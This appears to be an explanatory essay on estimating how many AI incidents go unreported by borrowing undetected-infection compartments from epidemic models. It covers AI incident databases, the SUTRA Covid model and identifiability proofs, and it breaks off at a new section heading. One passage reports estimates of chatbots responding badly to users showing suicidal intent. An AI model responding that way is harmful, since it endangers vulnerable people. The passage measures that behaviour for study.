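# Estimating unreported AI incidents with the undetected-infection compartment of epidemic models

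## Undetected infections, unreported incidents and the question

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Several organisations keep public databases of such incidents, compiled mostly from news reports. These databases omit incidents that no journalist, court or company has made public, and nobody knows how many there are. Epidemiologists have worked on a similar problem for longer. Clinics and laboratories record only some infections during an outbreak, so some epidemic models include a separate group, or compartment, for people whose infections have not been detected. Researchers estimate the size of that compartment from confirmed cases, testing data and surveys. If the same structure worked for AI, researchers could use the number of reported incidents to estimate the number of unreported ones.

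### The SIR model with an undetected compartment

In the SIR model every member of a population of n people belongs to one of three compartments. Susceptible people (S) can still catch the infection, infectious people (I) have it and can pass it on, and removed people (R) have recovered or died and play no further part. Each infectious person makes contacts that would transmit the infection at a rate β, and a proportion S/n of those contacts fall on someone who is still susceptible. Infectious people recover at a rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Three equations give the daily change in each compartment:

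dS/dt = −β I S/n

dI/dt = β I S/n − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 are infectious, with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day. Almost everyone else is still susceptible, so about 30 people are infected on the first day while 10 recover, and the outbreak grows. Once only a third of the town is susceptible, every 100 infectious people infect 10 others a day while 10 recover, and the outbreak stops growing. Epidemiologists call this decline in the number of susceptible people depletion.

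Bergström, Favero and Britton (2025), in *Identifiability in epidemic models with prior immunity and under-reporting*, divide the infectious people into a reported group (Iᵣ) and an unreported group (Iᵤ). People go unreported because they have no symptoms, because tests are scarce, or because health authorities change whom they test. If Λ stands for all new infections per day, the split is:

Λ = (βᵣ Iᵣ + βᵤ Iᵤ) S/n

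dIᵣ/dt = p Λ − γ Iᵣ

dIᵤ/dt = (1 − p) Λ − γ Iᵤ

The model now splits new infections, with a share p going to the reported group and the rest to the unreported group. With p = 0.2, 6 of the town's 30 new infections are reported and 24 are not. People in both groups recover at the same rate γ, but the groups can transmit at different rates, βᵣ and βᵤ, for instance because people with a positive test stay at home. Unreported people still infect others and so reduce the number of susceptible people. Adding the two groups together gives the ordinary SIR model. If both groups transmit at the same rate, p affects only how many infections are recorded, not the course of the epidemic.

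Four kinds of information can help estimate p. The first is the shape of the case curve, because unrecorded infections deplete the pool of susceptible people just as recorded ones do. In the town above, growth stops when about 6,700 people have caught the infection, though only about 1,300 of them are on record. The second is testing data, which indicate how thoroughly people have looked for infections. A high positivity (the share of tests that come back positive) suggests that testing misses many. The third is a survey that tests randomly chosen people, whether or not they feel ill, and so measures infection in the whole population within a known error. The fourth is later outcomes such as deaths, which can be used to estimate earlier infections. If one infection in 200 is fatal, 50 deaths imply about 10,000 infections.

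Bergström and colleagues prove that case counts alone cannot separate p from the transmission rate and pre-existing immunity, and that a sample survey can resolve the ambiguity.

### What counts as an AI incident, and who collects them

An infection has a biological definition, but AI incidents had no agreed definition as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). The paper's own working definition includes both events that caused harm and near misses. The two best-known collections of AI incidents have different criteria for what counts as an incident.

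The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment. Its editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). A near harm needs an outside intervention, so an event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. A wrong answer from a chatbot that nobody relied on is normally at most an "issue", the editors' term for a hazard without a qualifying event.

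The second collection is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm, including violations of rights, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD applies these definitions loosely. The monitor's entries for 14 November 2026 include an attempted voice-cloning fraud in Kastoria, Greece, labelled an incident although the elderly couple lost no money, and United Nations talks in Geneva about autonomous weapons, labelled a hazard. The fraud could qualify as a near harm in the AI Incident Database, but the talks would not be recorded there because they involved no incident.

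Collection methods also differ. The AI Incident Database depends on people who submit material, mostly news articles, and on editors who decide whether a submission describes a new incident or adds a report to an existing one. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions in spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit passively, passing on articles about incidents they have read about. The database's contents therefore depend partly on what a small group of people reads.

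The OECD's monitor identifies AI incidents automatically from news coverage. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents and hazards worldwide. The monitor can also count one event more than once, because an article published more than four days after the event is likely to be treated as a separate event. Lawsuits and retrospectives often appear months or years later.

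In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 14,530 entries in the OECD's monitor (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards). By mid-November, the OECD total had reached about 19,051. In mid-September, the newest incident on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697, and the newest report was number 7977. Editors sometimes merge duplicates, so the exact count may be a little lower than these serial numbers.

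The tenfold gap between the two collections comes at least partly from hazards, duplicates and general trend stories. The gap gives little idea of how many incidents both miss.

### Three factors in every count

Mengesha and colleagues observe that any raw count of incidents mixes the scale on which people use AI, the frequency of harm per use, and the chance that a harm gets observed and reported. As an identity:

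**reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reported share**

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The first two factors multiply to the true number of incidents, and the reported share is the counterpart of p in the epidemic model. Suppose that an AI product had 10 million uses last year and caused 40 harms per million uses, and that 5 percent of the harms reached a database. The database then gained 20 reports. This year it gained 40:

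| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Harms | Reported share | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10 million | 40 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Use doubled | 20 million | 40 | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| The product became more dangerous | 10 million | 80 | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| Reporting improved | 10 million | 40 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Use quadrupled and the product became safer | 40 million | 20 | 800 | 5% | 40 |

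The reports alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. In the case where reporting improved, the true number of harms did not change. In the last row, each use is half as dangerous as it was a year earlier.

The share of incidents that the AI Incident Database records can change with how hard its editors search. The database added 101 incidents, numbered 1153 to 1253, between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*). Between May and July 2026 it added 148, almost 50% more. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading the clusters in the later batch as measures of how often harm occurred. Some of the new entries came from going through older reporting. Others came from Kosovo, where fake election videos had prompted Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 titles concern Kosovo, and the reported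 share for that country jumped because of this search.

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) concentrates on exposure. A rate has a numerator, the harms that someone counted, and a denominator, the opportunities for harm. Santoro writes that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators can obtain both the number of crashes and the miles driven. Santoro cites an estimate that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, but nobody counts the individual hiring decisions that AI shapes.

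In medicine, the rate of harm can be calculated per model output, per clinical decision that a model informed, or per patient encounter in which a system was active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which no clinician sees, so the choice of denominator greatly changes the rate for the same number of harms.

Santoro is right that a count without exposure cannot give a rate, but adding exposure is not enough to find the rate of harm. Reports per unit of exposure equal harm per unit of exposure multiplied by the share of harm that is reported, so a rise could come from either factor. Self-driving cars are easier to measure partly because companies must report crashes, which should keep the reported share high.

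Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when users in the United States sought support. They started from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, then factored in published user numbers and OpenAI's data on how often its models respond badly. They estimated that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. The number of conversations tripled, while the rate of bad responses fell from about 60 to 33 percent.

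The databases hold only a handful of individual cases that fit the question. The number in the AI Incident Database rose from two to six. In the OECD's monitor, raw matches rose from 8 to 77, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Cases tripled in both databases, and so did exposure. The estimated danger per conversation fell by nearly half, but dividing cases by exposure would suggest that it hadn't changed. For the identity to balance, the reported share must have risen by a factor of about 1.8. This figure is only illustrative, because the case numbers are tiny and the estimate assumes that OpenAI's data hold for every other company's chatbot. The factor also includes any change in how often a bad conversation ends in a suicide or similar crisis, since those are what the databases record.

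### Three ways for an incident to stay hidden

The reported share of incidents is the product of the shares that pass each of several steps, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The maintainers of a database then have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. "Undetected", the usual word for infections outside the record, covers at least three different states when applied to incidents.

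In some cases nobody noticed the harm. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone noticing the pattern. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a harm that nobody has yet detected is at most an issue, so the database excludes such incidents by definition.

In other cases, someone noticed the harm but did not link it to AI. One entry on the AI Incident Database page concerns Rebecca Green, an Australian patient whose medical record included a false claim of drug use. Green knew that an AI system was transcribing the appointment. A patient who did not know might have blamed the urologist, and the error would have been recorded as an ordinary mistake or not recorded at all.

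Finally, someone may have known of the harm and its link to AI but not reported it, for reasons such as embarrassment or legal advice. Companies can have a lot of information that the public lacks. On 16 September 2026, Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, covered the incidents OpenAI had chosen to disclose. Ten days later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Dividing the first figure by the second would not give the share of incidents reported, because the two may cover different kinds of event and many of the cases under investigation may have harmed nobody.

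Suppose people notice half of all harms and link 40 percent of those to AI, and 10 percent of the linked ones reach a database. The reported share is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2 percent. If press interest doubles the last factor, reports double, but half of all harms still go unnoticed. A survey of harms people remember could find at most the noticed half, and only if it also established which of those harms involved AI.

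Infections can stay out of the record in similar ways. One person has no symptoms, another mistakes the illness for a cold, and a third tests positive at home and doesn't tell a clinic. But a laboratory test given to a random sample at the right time can detect all three infections. No such test exists for AI incidents. Company records might reveal harms that someone knew about and kept quiet, but finding unnoticed harms would require comparing what a system did with what it should have done.

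The reported share also varies between kinds of incident, whereas Bergström and colleagues' model uses a single p for every infection. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that news-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

AI incidents can be divided into reported and unreported just as infections can, because the division only classifies cases. The rest of an epidemic model and the methods for estimating p depend on facts about infections. Undetected cases cause new cases, and each case reduces the limited number of susceptible people. Laboratories know how many tests they have run, and surveys can identify undetected cases. Which of these features have counterparts among AI incidents?

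## What case counts alone can prove about hidden infections

Depletion is the most useful of these features to a researcher who has only case counts, but it barely affects the case curve early in an outbreak. Suppose two towns of 10,000 people, Northtown and Southtown, have each reported 20 infections. Clinics find half of all infections in Northtown and a tenth in Southtown, so 40 people have caught the disease in Northtown and 200 in Southtown. Almost everyone in both towns is still susceptible, so infections grow at nearly the same rate and the two case curves look alike. By the time each town has reported 500 infections, 1,000 people have caught the disease in Northtown and 5,000 in Southtown. At the transmission rate from the earlier example, β = 0.3 per day, 100 infectious people now infect 27 others a day in Northtown and 15 in Southtown. Growth in reported cases therefore slows first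 in Southtown, which is the only difference between the towns that appears in the case counts.

Agrawal, Kanitkar and Vidyasagar (2021), in *SUTRA*, showed how poorly early cases determine the number of hidden infections. They took an older model in which infected people start without symptoms and are recorded only when they develop them, at a rate δ. They simulated an outbreak with no noise in the data, then tried to recover the parameters from the growth of recorded cases. Their estimate of the transmission rate was 0.201, close to the true value of 0.2, but their estimate of δ was 0.01, ten times the true value of 0.001. At the peak, this model has γ/δ hidden people for each recorded one, so with γ = 0.08 the estimate would be 8 when the true number was 80.

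### The SUTRA model

Agrawal, Kanitkar and Vidyasagar designed their own model to avoid this difficulty and applied it to Covid-19 in India and elsewhere. SUTRA stands for Susceptible, Undetected, Tested (positive) and Removed Approach. Everyone who catches the virus is at first undetected. Contact tracing then finds some of them, mostly people who caught it within the past week, so the model moves a fixed share of new infections into the tested group. That share is the reported share p, which the paper calls the detection rate and writes as ε. With S, U, T and R as shares of the population, the equations are:

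dS/dt = −β S U

dU/dt = (1 − p) β S U − γ U

dT/dt = p β S U − γ T

dR/dt = γ (U + T)

The model assumes that people who test positive go into quarantine and infect nobody, so new infections depend on U but not on T. In Bergström and colleagues' model, both groups infect others.

SUTRA also has a "reach" parameter, ρ, the share of the population that the epidemic has access to. A virus that circulates in only a few cities cannot infect people elsewhere. In *SUTRA*, the slides of a talk to Indian actuaries, Vidyasagar (2021) gave gated communities as a local example, since the virus may enter them months after spreading through the rest of a city.

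None of the equations above can be fitted directly, because nobody observes S or U. Agrawal and colleagues therefore derive an equation that contains only detected cases. Below, T is the number of active detected cases, C is the total number detected so far, and n is the population size.

1. New infections enter the undetected and tested groups in the ratio 1 − p to p, and people leave both groups at the same rate. Once p has been stable for a while, the number of undetected people is therefore T(1 − p)/p.
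2. New detected cases are a share p of all new infections. Substituting the number of undetected people makes them β(1 − p) × S × T, where S is the susceptible share of the people within reach.
3. If clinics have detected C cases, C/p people have caught the virus, out of ρn within reach. The susceptible share is then 1 − C/(pρn).

Together these steps give:

**new detected cases = β(1 − p) × T × (1 − C/(pρn))**

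Agrawal and colleagues rearrange this into what they call the fundamental equation:

T = (new detected cases) / (β(1 − p)) + (C × T) / (pρn)

Governments publish new cases, the total C is their sum, and T follows from new cases and the recovery rate. The only unknowns are β(1 − p) and pρ, and a linear regression on the daily figures estimates both. (The full model has a further constant to correct for past infections when p changes. It is zero in the first phase of an epidemic.)

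Suppose a country has 1 million people. At the start of the epidemic, every 100 active detected cases lead to 20 new detected cases a day. By the time clinics have detected 10,000 cases in total, every 100 active detected cases lead to 10 new ones a day. This rate falls in a straight line as total detected cases rise, so it would reach zero at 20,000, when nobody within reach is left to infect. Hence pρn = 20,000 and, since n is 1 million, pρ = 0.02.

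Such a line can also appear without depletion. If people in this country had gradually halved their contacts while the 10,000 cases accumulated, new cases per 100 active ones could have fallen from 20 to 10. The regression counts any such fall as depletion, so it would return the same 0.02 even if hardly anyone had caught the virus.

Agrawal and colleagues account for changes in behaviour and new variants by dividing the pandemic into phases and fitting each one separately. They average cases over seven days, lengthen a phase until the fit is stable, and start another when the equation no longer matches the data. When a phase has few data points or large errors, the regression can return a negative parameter, in which case they switch to a second fitting method. This procedure can detect a lockdown, but a slow change within a phase is harder to detect.

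The model for India has 18 phases, the last beginning in June 2022. Its fitted curve follows reported cases closely, but a model whose parameters can change about every seven weeks should be able to do that. The close fit is therefore weak evidence that the model correctly explains each rise and fall.

### Detection rate or reach

In the country of 1 million, clinics might detect 2 percent of infections if the virus can reach everyone, 5 percent if it can reach 40 percent of people, or 20 percent if it can reach 10 percent. The first 10,000 detected cases would then mean 500,000, 200,000 or 50,000 infections. With a small adjustment to β to keep β(1 − p) the same, all three combinations produce identical daily case counts.

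Agrawal and colleagues first interpreted the product pρ as the detection rate. They dropped this interpretation when the fitted value rose about a thousandfold in the early months of the pandemic. To explain that rise, testing would have had to become a thousand times more thorough, whereas a virus spreading through a country from a few travellers can easily increase its reach that much. They also prove that any series of detected cases is consistent with infinitely many histories of total infections. If the total number of infections at the start is known, only finitely many histories remain, and the history of the first phase is unique.

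In practice nobody knows the number of infections at the start either, so modellers calibrate the model in one of two ways. They can adjust the initial p until the model's total matches a serosurvey, which tests blood samples for antibodies to estimate how many people have ever had the infection. Or they can pick a date by which the virus has probably reached all parts of society, set ρ close to 1, and calculate p from the product.

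Both methods can go wrong. A serosurvey that uses leftover blood samples from a period of high infection will overestimate past infections, because many uninfected people avoid clinics at such times. The assumption about reach (ρ) needs correcting for vaccination, which lowers ρ, and for loss of immunity, which raises it. By mid-2022 the fitted reach for the United States was about 1.3, so it cannot literally be a share of the population. Agrawal and colleagues say the model cannot be calibrated with confidence where there is no good serosurvey and reach is clearly well below 1. They left China out of their comparison of 32 countries because they had no calibration for it.

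The estimate for India, which used a serosurvey from December 2020, was that the country had detected 1 infection in 32. Reach at the time was estimated at 0.45, so the product of the detection rate and reach was about 0.014. Without the survey, a detection rate of 1 in 71 and a reach of 1 would have fitted the reported cases just as well, because they give the same product. The model's totals also agreed with two other Indian serosurveys, which is better evidence for the 1 in 32 than the fit to reported cases. The corresponding estimates were about 1 in 17 for South Africa and between 1 in 3.5 and 1 in 4.3 for the United States. The estimate for the United Kingdom rose from 1 in 9.3 to more than 1 in 3.

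The Indian figure hardly changed from March 2020 to mid-2022, and for most phases the paper gives it as 32 ± 0. This steadiness comes partly from the method. When several values of p fit a new phase, Agrawal and colleagues choose the one closest to the previous phase's, reasoning that detection changes little between phases. The ± 0 also leaves out error in the starting value, which depends on a survey with errors of its own. In Delhi, detection seems to have improved considerably. *Incorporating false negative tests in epidemiological models for SARS-CoV-2 transmission* estimates 34 to 53 infections per reported case there in July 2020 and 13 to 22 in January 2021, and serosurveys gave similar figures. One city can differ from the country, but a change of this size makes a constant national rate less plausible.

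### Three unknowns and two equations

Bergström and colleagues prove that a simpler model has the same problem as SUTRA, so the problem isn't peculiar to SUTRA's reach parameter. In their model, everyone in the population mixes with everyone else, so reach is complete, but a proportion π is immune from the start because of vaccination or earlier infection. The three unknowns are p, π and the average transmission rate β. They treat the recovery rate γ as known.

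In this model there are always (1 − p)/p unreported infectious people for every reported one. The total rate at which people infect others is therefore proportional to the reported number Iᵣ, with a factor of β/p. This makes it possible to calculate how many susceptible people remain at any time from the reported cases alone, and to write the whole epidemic as one equation:

dIᵣ/dt = Iᵣ × (A − B i₀) × exp(−B J) − γ Iᵣ

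Here i₀ is the share of the population with a reported infection at the start, and J is the total number of days reported people have been infectious so far, divided by the population. The three unknowns, p, π and β, occur only in the combinations A = β(1 − π) and B = β/p. Perfect data on reported cases would determine A and B, but many values of the three unknowns give the same A and B, and therefore exactly the same case curve.

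A divided by γ is the effective reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infectious person infects at the start of the outbreak, given existing immunity. A divided by B is p(1 − π), the reported share of infections multiplied by the share of the population that can catch the infection. This product corresponds to SUTRA's pρ. In both models, the case curve determines only the product, not the two shares separately.

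For instance, suppose clinics report 40 percent of infections, 30 percent of people are immune at the start, and one infectious person would infect 1.9 others if nobody were immune. An outbreak with no prior immunity, a reported share of 28 percent and a reproduction number of 1.33 would produce the same case curve. (Bergström and colleagues print 24 percent and 1.14 for the second outbreak, but those values break one of the theorem's two conditions.) A modeller who wrongly assumed that nobody was immune would underestimate both the reported share and how contagious the disease is.

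The total size of an outbreak gives a simple way to see the ambiguity. If z is the share of initially susceptible people who eventually catch the infection and R is the effective reproduction number, then in a large population:

1 − z = exp(−R z)

With R = 1.5, the solution is z = 0.583, so 58.3 percent of susceptible people catch the infection. Now suppose reported cases end up equal to 5.83 percent of the population. Reported cases are p(1 − π)z, so p(1 − π) = 0.10. In a town of 10,000, clinics have reported 583 cases, and the following situations are all consistent with them:

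| Immune at the start (π) | Reported share (p) | Share of the population infected | All infections | Unreported infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 58% | 5,830 | 5,247 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 29% | 2,915 | 2,332 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 12% | 1,166 | 583 |

The daily case counts are also the same in all three rows, so watching the outbreak more closely would not help tell them apart. But if nobody were immune, one infectious person would infect 1.5 others in the top row, 3 in the middle and 7.5 in the bottom.

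The case counts do limit how many infections could have gone unreported. Because π cannot be negative, p is at least 0.10, so the town had at most nine unreported infections for every reported one. At the other extreme, p = 1 and π = 0.9, and every infection was reported. Case counts alone give this wide range, but only because infection used up susceptible people.

Knowing any one of the three unknowns determines the other two, so knowing π determines p. For a new disease, such as the coronavirus in Wuhan at the beginning of 2020, knowing that nobody is immune is enough to determine p only if everyone mixes with everyone else. Hardly anyone in India was immune in early 2020 either, yet the fitted product rose a thousandfold as the virus reached more people. To determine p from case counts, a researcher has to know how much of the population the epidemic can reach, as well as how much of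 it is immune.

A sample survey can supply the missing number. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks in a population of 10,000, with p = 0.4, π = 0.3 and a reproduction number that would be 1.9 without immunity. In one test, they surveyed 1,000 random people for immunity before the outbreak, then calculated the other two parameters from the reported outbreak's growth rate and final size. The estimates of p averaged 0.407 (standard deviation 0.037), and those of the reproduction number averaged 1.898 (standard deviation 0.091).

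In another test they surveyed 1,000 people at the peak and estimated p directly, as the share of infectious people whose infection had been reported. The averages were again close to the truth, but the standard deviation of the reproduction number was 0.274, three times as large. Few people are infectious at once, even at the peak. By the model's equations, the sample would contain only about two dozen of them, enough to estimate p to within roughly 0.1. The paper's standard deviation for p in this test, 0.025, therefore looks too small, and a survey of immunity is probably the safer choice for an outbreak of this kind.

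Both tests assume that p stays the same throughout the outbreak. Bergström and colleagues acknowledge that in practice reporting changes with testing policy and people's willingness to see a doctor, and that several surveys during an outbreak would then probably be needed. They also used data from the complete outbreak, from first growth to final size, and leave open how well the method would work halfway through.

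### SUTRA's forecasts for India's second wave

Agrawal, Kanitkar and Vidyasagar advised the Indian government during the pandemic. All three sat on a committee that used an earlier model to conclude in October 2020 that India's first wave had passed its peak, according to The Wire's *Official COVID projections were toppled by virus variants*. In late February 2021, Agrawal said in an interview that the model suggested about 500,000 more cases over the next ten weeks. By mid-April, India was reporting that many cases in less than three days.

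On 2 April 2021 the modellers told a senior official that the second wave would peak by the third week of April and would probably stay at around 100,000 cases a day. India instead reported 200,739 cases on 15 April, 314,835 on 22 April and more than 400,000 on 1 May, according to The Tribune's *Could not predict exact nature of 2nd wave*.

In Down To Earth's *SUTRA modellers’ claim of India reaching herd immunity last September was wrong*, the physicist Gautam Menon of Ashoka University disputed the team's claim that India had reached herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that infections start to decline. He also said that the modellers had consistently underrated epidemiology.

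The later version of SUTRA supports Menon on herd immunity. Its estimates of reach, the share of the population accessible to the virus, are 0.36 for late August 2020 and 0.42 for the end of October, so the first wave subsided while more than half of the population was still inaccessible. Case counts alone could not have shown this, because the curve can look the same whether cases fall after most of the country has caught the virus or after most of a smaller, accessible group has.

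The threshold for herd immunity also rose. By Vidyasagar's figures, one infectious person would infect at most 1.6 others in a fully susceptible population during the first wave, so infections would start to fall once 37.5 percent of people had caught the virus. During the second wave, that number was as high as 3.8, which raised the threshold to about 75 percent.

In *MST*, a statement issued through the Ministry of Science and Technology on 2 May 2021, Agrawal, Kanitkar and Vidyasagar responded to press reports that the government had ignored their March warning of a second wave. They wrote that they had given no such warning and that their forecast of 2 April had been "incorrect". They argued that a mathematical model can predict the future only while the virus and its ability to spread do not change much, and that this virus was changing so fast that forecasts needed adjustment "sometimes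 almost daily". Vidyasagar later also attributed the wave to public complacency, the late start of vaccination and India's lack of capacity to sequence virus samples before March 2021. In his view, India could have made the wave less severe but could not have prevented it.

The fitted parameters are consistent with this defence. Agrawal and colleagues date a new phase of the pandemic from 30 March 2021. Its parameters kept changing for 25 days, while reach rose from 0.46 to 0.83. The forecast of 2 April came three days into this change. With a detection rate of 1 in 32, the ceiling on detected cases rose from about 1.4 to 2.6 percent of the population, and the older data contained no sign of the increase. The defence also implies a serious limitation, because a government most needs a forecast when the parameters are about to change.

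On 29 April, after the parameters had settled, the team forecast a peak between 4 and 8 May. Infections did peak in the first week of May, according to IIT Kanpur's *Covid-19 Prediction Model*, a page about the work of a different group at Agrawal's university. Agrawal and colleagues also list as successes their forecasts of the Delta wave's peaks in the United Kingdom, made ten days ahead, and in the United States, made more than a month ahead. They compiled this list themselves and included only successes, so it doesn't show how often their forecasts were right.

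Even the accurate forecasts are not evidence that 31 of every 32 Indian infections went undetected. The model can forecast detected cases within a phase using only β(1 − p) and pρ. Its forecast for early May would have been the same if India had detected 1 infection in 39 and the virus had reached everyone, or if India had detected 1 in 16 and the virus had reached 41 percent of the population.

The hidden share matters more for forecasts beyond the current phase, because undetected infections leave people immune. Vidyasagar's November 2021 scenarios for a third wave used two values, 33 and 37 infections per detected case, and the higher value gave a lower peak. In his most pessimistic scenario, β rose by about 70 percent and India had fewer than 150,000 new cases a day. The Omicron variant then raised the fitted β by about 150 percent within weeks, so the third wave couldn't be used to test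 either value.

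## The same equations applied to incidents that do not infect

Case counts limit the possible number of hidden infections only because each infection can cause others and uses up a susceptible person. Most AI incidents do neither. Suppose a company sells hiring software with a fault that makes it reject qualified applicants who have gaps in their employment history. Each wrongful rejection is an incident, and hardly any reach a database. The terms of the epidemic model compare with these rejections as follows:

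| Term | In an outbreak | For the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible people (S) | People who can still catch the infection | Applicants with employment gaps, who can suffer a second rejection next week |
| Transmission (β) | Infectious people infect others | None, because one fault causes all the rejections |
| Infectious period (1/γ) | The days until a person recovers | None, although the fault itself may last for years |
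| Removal (R) | People recover or die one at a time | The company corrects the software, which ends all further rejections at once |
| Closed population (n) | The town has 10,000 residents | None, because new employers and new applicants keep arriving |
| Reported share (p) | The share of infections that clinics record | The share of rejections that reach a database |

Only the reported share carries over unchanged from the epidemic model. Susceptible people correspond loosely to exposure, but wrongful rejections don't reduce exposure. Some other incidents reduce it slightly. For example, the victim of a voice-cloning fraud may hang up on the next caller. But even if the fraud reaches 1 in 1,000 bank customers and makes every victim immune, the number of possible victims falls by only 0.1 percent, far too little to see in a curve of reports.

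Setting β to zero in the SIR equations would stop all new incidents, so the transmission term needs a replacement. The natural one is the rate λ at which AI use produces incidents, equal to exposure multiplied by harm per unit of exposure. Reports then arrive at the rate pλ, and hidden incidents accumulate at the rate (1 − p)λ.

### Why independent incidents do not reveal the reported share

Suppose incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ per year. The number in a given year then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly y incidents is e^(−λ) λ^y / y!. Each incident is recorded with probability p, independently of the others. Statisticians call this random loss of events "thinning".

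To get z reports, there must be z reported incidents and some number k of hidden ones. Adding up the probabilities for every possible k gives:

P(z reports) = Σₖ [e^(−λ) λ^(z+k) / (z+k)!] × [(z+k)! / (z! k!)] × p^z (1 − p)^k

The factor (z+k)! cancels, and everything that does not depend on k can move outside the sum:

P(z reports) = e^(−λ) (pλ)^z / z! × Σₖ ((1 − p)λ)^k / k!

The remaining sum equals e^((1−p)λ), so:

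**P(z reports) = e^(−pλ) (pλ)^z / z!**

The number of reports a year again follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of pλ, so it depends on the two unknowns only through their product. With 1,000 incidents a year and a reported share of 10 percent, a database gains 100 reports a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10. With 10,000 incidents and a reported share of 1 percent, the distribution of yearly counts is identical, and so is the distribution of gaps between reports. Even a century of data would give only a precise estimate of the average of 100 reports a year, and could not distinguish 900 unreported incidents a year from 9,900.

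The number of hidden incidents is also independent of the number of reports. If a year with λ = 1,000 and p = 10 percent happens to have 130 reports, the expected number of hidden incidents is still 900. Multiplying the 130 reports by ten would overestimate the total for that year.

Real incidents often come in bursts, which the Poisson distribution does not allow for. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) gives the corresponding result for the negative binomial distribution, a common model for counts that vary more than Poisson counts. Thinning again multiplies the average by p and does not change the parameter that describes the extra variation, so negative binomial counts have the same ambiguity.

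The number of incidents is even harder to estimate when the rates can change over time. If incidents occur at a rate λ(t) and the reported share is p(t), reports arrive at the rate p(t)λ(t). Any history of incidents that never falls below the reported rate fits the data perfectly, because p(t) can be chosen to make the product equal the reported rate. In the town of 10,000 people, depletion limited unreported infections to nine for every reported one, but independent incidents have no such limit. If p is constant, reports show how fast incidents are growing, but not how many there are.

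The same problem arises when events are mapped by location instead of tracked over time. *Analyzing spatial point processes degraded by displacement and imperfect detection* (2026) deals with events whose frequency and chance of detection both vary from place to place, and its results for thinned data depend on being able to separate the two.

Waiting for late reports helps with only part of the problem. *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay* (2018) splits past events into those already observed and those still hidden, and estimates the hidden ones from the usual delay. The method assumes that every event will eventually be observed. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) drops that assumption for dengue fever in Brazil, where some patients never see a doctor. Correcting for delay then gives only the number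 of cases that will eventually be recorded, and a low number could mean either that few cases occurred or that many went unreported.

### Mistaking lost interest for depletion

An epidemic model fitted to independent incidents would still produce an estimate. Suppose criminals commit 400 voice-cloning frauds a week for a year. Newspapers ignore the first few, then cover many, then lose interest. Total reports level off at 1,000, although 20,800 frauds have taken place, so the true reported share is 4.8 percent.

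An analyst who fits an SIR model reads the levelling-off as depletion. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and no prior immunity, an outbreak ends after infecting 58.3 percent of the population, so the analyst calculates:

p = 1,000 / (0.583 × N)

N is the number of people who could have become victims. If the analyst counts the 100,000 customers of one bank, p is 1.7 percent and the model implies 58,300 frauds. If the analyst counts the 10 million adults in a country, p falls to 0.017 percent and the estimate rises to 5.83 million. The reports are the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes from the choice of N. Epidemiologists can take a town's population from a census, but no comparable source defines the population at risk of an AI incident.

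The reproduction number depends on another arbitrary choice, the length of the infectious period. Doctors can observe how long patients remain infectious, but a fraud has no infectious period, so the analyst would have to make one up. If reports initially grow by 5 percent a day, a period of ten days implies a reproduction number of 1.5, while a period of five days implies 1.25. With the shorter period, the outbreak ends after infecting 37 percent of the population, and the estimate for the bank rises from 1.7 to 2.7 percent.

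A close fit would not reveal the mistake. If press interest rises and falls in the shape of an epidemic curve, the model matches the reports exactly. It also predicts that the frauds are almost over, even though criminals still commit 400 a week.

### Incidents that spread

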